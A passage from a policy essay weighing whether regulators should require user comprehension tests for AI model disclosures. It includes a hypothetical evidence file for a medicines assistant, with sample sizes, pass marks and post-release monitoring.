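Regulators sometimes test their own disclosures. PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) reports that the European Commission tested its icons for AI-generated content with users, and that the icons performed better with a text label such as "modified". The icons are optional, and using them doesn't prove compliance. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argued in a submission on the EU's labelling code that requiring user testing before deployment is essential.

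### What regulators could require

One option is to add no new duty and rely on lawsuits, competition and general consumer law. *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025), a paper on the website of the technology trade association CCIA, argues that Article 50 needs a flexible approach that respects necessity and proportionality. The paper is about disclosure, not comprehension tests, but a compulsory test would be less flexible than a duty to be clear. Relying on competition is a problem because people who misunderstand a message usually don't know it. A user who thinks a pharmacist has checked every answer has no reason to complain or switch to a clearer product.

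Regulators could instead require companies to publish comprehension results, without setting a pass mark. The results could appear in the system cards or similar documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already publish, which give test results for new models. However, a company can redesign its app without changing the model, so the report would have to include the exact screen tested and the date of the test.

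A publication rule should also require companies that haven't run a test to disclose that. Otherwise, the easiest way to avoid bad publicity would be not to test. Companies could also choose easy questions. A score of 97% on whether users understand that AI can make mistakes looks better than 91% on whether they understand if an answer allows for their kidney disease, although the second result is far more useful. A common list of messages to test for each subject would make the results easier to compare.

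Regulators could also require a test only where mistakes can cause serious harm. They could start with the subjects where the European Commission says chatbots are likely to need repeated reminders, which include financial advice, insurance, legal assistance, health advice and complaints handling. A test would then be compulsory for the medicines assistant but not for a recipe finder.

The strictest option is to make a pass mark a condition of release. This gives companies the strongest reason to fix a confusing screen, but it will delay some good products. The medicines assistant would have about a one-in-five chance of failing a test with 620 people even if 94% of users would understand each of its five primary messages. A regulator would need staff who could distinguish a chance failure from a real problem, as the FDA's reviewers tried to do with naloxone.

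Finally, companies could test their users' understanding after release. Each quarter, the medicines assistant could ask 200 randomly chosen users a comprehension question, and the company would investigate if fewer than 180 answered correctly. If 94% of users still understand the message, the chance of a false alarm is about 1%. If the rate has fallen to 85%, the chance of detecting the drop is about 97%. These figures assume that the people who answer are typical users, but those who find the message confusing may be more likely to skip the question. Monitoring is good at detecting changes, but a company that relies on it alone will release a message without first testing whether it confuses people.

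A sensible rule would depend on how the company keeps its product safe. If it relies on a caveat to send people with kidney disease to a pharmacist, it should have to show that people understand the caveat. If its software asks users about kidney disease and withholds the answer from those who have it, the company should mainly have to show that the software works. For high-stakes subjects, the rule would require the company to meet a pass mark on a test before release, publish the results and continue monitoring afterwards. For other subjects, publishing the results is probably enough.

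### Objections to a required test

The most immediate objections to requiring tests before release are cost and delay, and European lawmakers gave similar reasons for relaxing the AI Act. If an interview costs $200, including recruitment and payment, a test with 620 people costs $124,000. That is about 12 cents per user for an assistant with a million users, but it could stop a two-person company from releasing anything. Delay can also harm people if the assistant would prevent more injuries than it causes.

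Shared wording would reduce the cost of testing. The FDA wrote and tested a naloxone label that any manufacturer could use, and a regulator or industry group could do the same for a confidence mark and a few common caveats. Companies would still need a smaller test of their own screens, because even good wording can fail in a new layout, as it did on the Narcan carton. Small companies could also start with a limited number of users and complete the full test before expanding. Neither measure removes the cost, so it makes sense to require testing only for products that could seriously hurt people.

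The objection that a general-purpose chatbot has no defined use is harder to answer. One answer is to apply the duty to each feature according to its intended purpose, so that a company that advertises help with medicines has to test that help. But a company could avoid the duty by writing "not for medical use" in its terms, even if millions of people kept asking the chatbot about their medicines.

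Regulators can deal with this by including foreseeable uses, as the AI Act already does in places. Its human oversight rules, for instance, cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and the European Commission tells companies to consider the audience they can foresee as well as the one they are targeting. A company could check its records for the most common dangerous subjects and test its main messages on those. This would leave many rare uses untested, so companies would have to rely on safeguards in the software for the dangerous ones.

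Frequent updates are a more manageable problem. Companies can keep the wording of the most important caveats the same, check a sample of answers after each update, and repeat the interviews only when something material has changed. The European Commission's *Article 13*, part of the AI Act, requires the instructions for a high-risk system to list any changes the company had already planned when the system was first assessed. Similarly, a company and a reviewer could agree before release on which updates won't need a new comprehension test, which would be much better than arguing about it after each update.

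Companies might also design their products to pass the test, which is sometimes what regulators want. If a company knows that interviewers will ask whether the answer allows for Leila's kidney disease, it may make the caveat clearer. But it could also put the expected answers on the screen in words that people can repeat without understanding them. An independent tester can make this harder by writing new scenarios and keeping them secret until the final test.

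A more serious risk is that companies will remove information to avoid being tested on it. An assistant can't fail questions about a confidence mark or a "Why this answer" panel that it doesn't have. Reviewers can prevent this by basing the list of messages on possible harms rather than on what is on the screen. They can fairly ask "What part of Sam's answer, if any, could be wrong?" whether or not there is a mark. If the company removes the mark and people then assume that nothing could be wrong, the product should fail.

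Another objection is that a pass could be used to justify releasing an unsafe product. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research centre, warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying once a human is involved. A comprehension test could give the same false reassurance. Many participants in *Building Trust* already assumed that health AI tools undergo safety checks, although current policy doesn't always guarantee them.

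An official-looking badge would probably make the problem worse. In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues, patients chose between labels for a heart-monitoring app. Mentioning regulatory approval was one of four changes that each made them about 14% to 19% more likely to trust the app. People might respond to "passed a comprehension test" in the same way, although passing wouldn't show that the advice is right. Regulators can reduce this risk by requiring evidence of accuracy first, banning companies from advertising the result and limiting each pass to the version tested. It would still be hard to stop a company from citing a pass in court.

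Better models may make caveats unnecessary. However, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people trust a system more when it is more accurate, and that people who trust automation more are less likely to notice its failures. Greater accuracy can still be worth this loss of vigilance. Suppose 150 of every 1,000 answers are wrong and people check 40% of the wrong ones, so they accept 90 wrong answers. If a better model gives only 10 wrong answers per 1,000 and people check just 5% of those, they accept 9 or 10. Total harm would return to its old level only if people asked about nine times as many questions, or if the remaining mistakes were about nine times as harmful.

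The objection is therefore right about some caveats. If nearly every answer is correct, a general reminder that AI makes mistakes may no longer be worth the space. But however much medicine the assistant knows, it can't know about a disease the user hasn't mentioned. A better assistant might ask, and the caveat would then matter less. Companies should be able to drop a message once they can show that the harm it was meant to prevent has become rare or that something else prevents it.

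### An evidence file for the medicines assistant

The following file is an example of what a company might submit before releasing the medicines assistant. It is not an existing standard, and no regulator has endorsed its figures. In this example, an independent reviewer sees the plan before the final test and the results afterwards.

| Part of the file | What the company submits | What the reviewer looks for |
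|---|---|---|
| Uses and messages | Intended and foreseeable uses, possible harms, and the five primary messages and one secondary message | An independent pharmacist finds no serious harm missing from the list |
| Accuracy | Pharmacists' judgements of about 470 answers on combining medicines, all marked 85% | The lower confidence bound on accuracy is at least 80% |
| Explanations | 200 answers, each run again after testers delete the facts listed as reasons | The advice changes in at least 90% of cases, not counting those a pharmacist can explain |
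| Sample | 620 adults who are new to the screen, including at least 230 with limited literacy | The company accounts for everyone it turned away |
| Understanding | Live interviews about fixed screens, with the questions and scoring rules settled beforehand | At least 573 of the 620 understand each primary message, which meets a 90% pass mark; the lower bound for people with limited literacy is at least 80% |
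| Dangerous misreadings | A separate count for each primary message | No more than 20 of the 620 give a dangerous answer, which keeps the upper bound below 5%; the same 5% limit applies to people with limited literacy |
| Noticing | A recall test with 200 other people, who use the screen for an unrelated task | At least 70% recall, after correction for guessing, that the assistant knows only what the user types |
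| Behaviour | An experiment with 780 other people, half of whom see the answers without the mark, caveats or panel | People catch more wrong answers with the full screen and still follow right ones |
| Software safeguards | Tests of the compulsory questions about kidney disease, pregnancy and other medicines | The fixed rules never show ibuprofen advice to someone who reports a condition that rules it out |
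| After release | Quarterly checks with 200 users, and an agreed list of changes that require a new test | The company has named the person who must act on an alarm |

The overall pass mark is harder to reach because 37% of the sample has limited literacy. If 87% of these readers understand a message, 98% of the others must understand it for the overall rate to be 94%. In the naloxone study, readers with normal literacy reached 98% on only some of the messages. The company should use its early tests to check whether it can reach the pass mark and, if necessary, improve the wording or recruit more people before the final test. It shouldn't recruit fewer people with limited literacy to make the mark easier to reach.

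The behavioural study would ask each participant to advise two invented customers, one given a wrong answer by the assistant and one given a right answer. Participants could tell each customer to follow the answer, ignore it or ask a pharmacist. If people catch 50% of the wrong answers without the mark, caveats and panel, and 60% with them, the study needs about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The reviewer should also check that people follow right answers nearly as often with these features as without them. With groups of this size, the company should be able to rule out a drop of more than 10 percentage points.

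The 70% target for noticing is a judgement, because there is no established benchmark. If 70% of users notice the caveat, 94% of those understand it and 80% of those apply it correctly to themselves, the caveat helps only 53% of users. That isn't enough protection for people with kidney disease, so the file also requires the software to ask users whether they have it.

The company and the reviewer should agree in advance on what happens if a message narrowly misses its pass mark. A reasonable rule is that the release can go ahead if the message stays within the limit on dangerous misreadings and the company publishes the result and rewrites the message by a set date. If a message exceeds that limit, the assistant may not answer the questions for which the message matters until a new version of the message passes.

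One test question is whether Sam could safely take ibuprofen if he stopped his blood-pressure tablets, and the screen doesn't give the answer. If only 403 people recognise this, but no more than 12 give the dangerous answer "yes", the message misses its pass mark but stays within the limit of 20 dangerous answers. The release could go ahead if the result for people with limited literacy was also within its limit. If 30 people said "yes", the assistant would have to stop answering questions about combining ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. Setting the rule beforehand avoids having to make a judgement after seeing the results, as the FDA did with naloxone.

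The reviewer should not accept ratings of how clear or trustworthy the screen seems in place of test results, or an average across all the messages in place of a result for each one, even if the figures look impressive.

The reviewer should not accept the best draft's score from development, or results from simulated readers, as a substitute for a final test on new people. If the confidence mark has failed the accuracy check, the reviewer should disregard evidence that people understand it. If the company moves a caveat behind a button after the test, the result no longer applies to that caveat.

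A company may also argue that its assistant has been available elsewhere for a year without complaints. The reviewer should ask whether people harmed by its advice would have known to complain. Someone with kidney disease who took ibuprofen on the assistant's advice and became ill a few weeks later might never connect the two.
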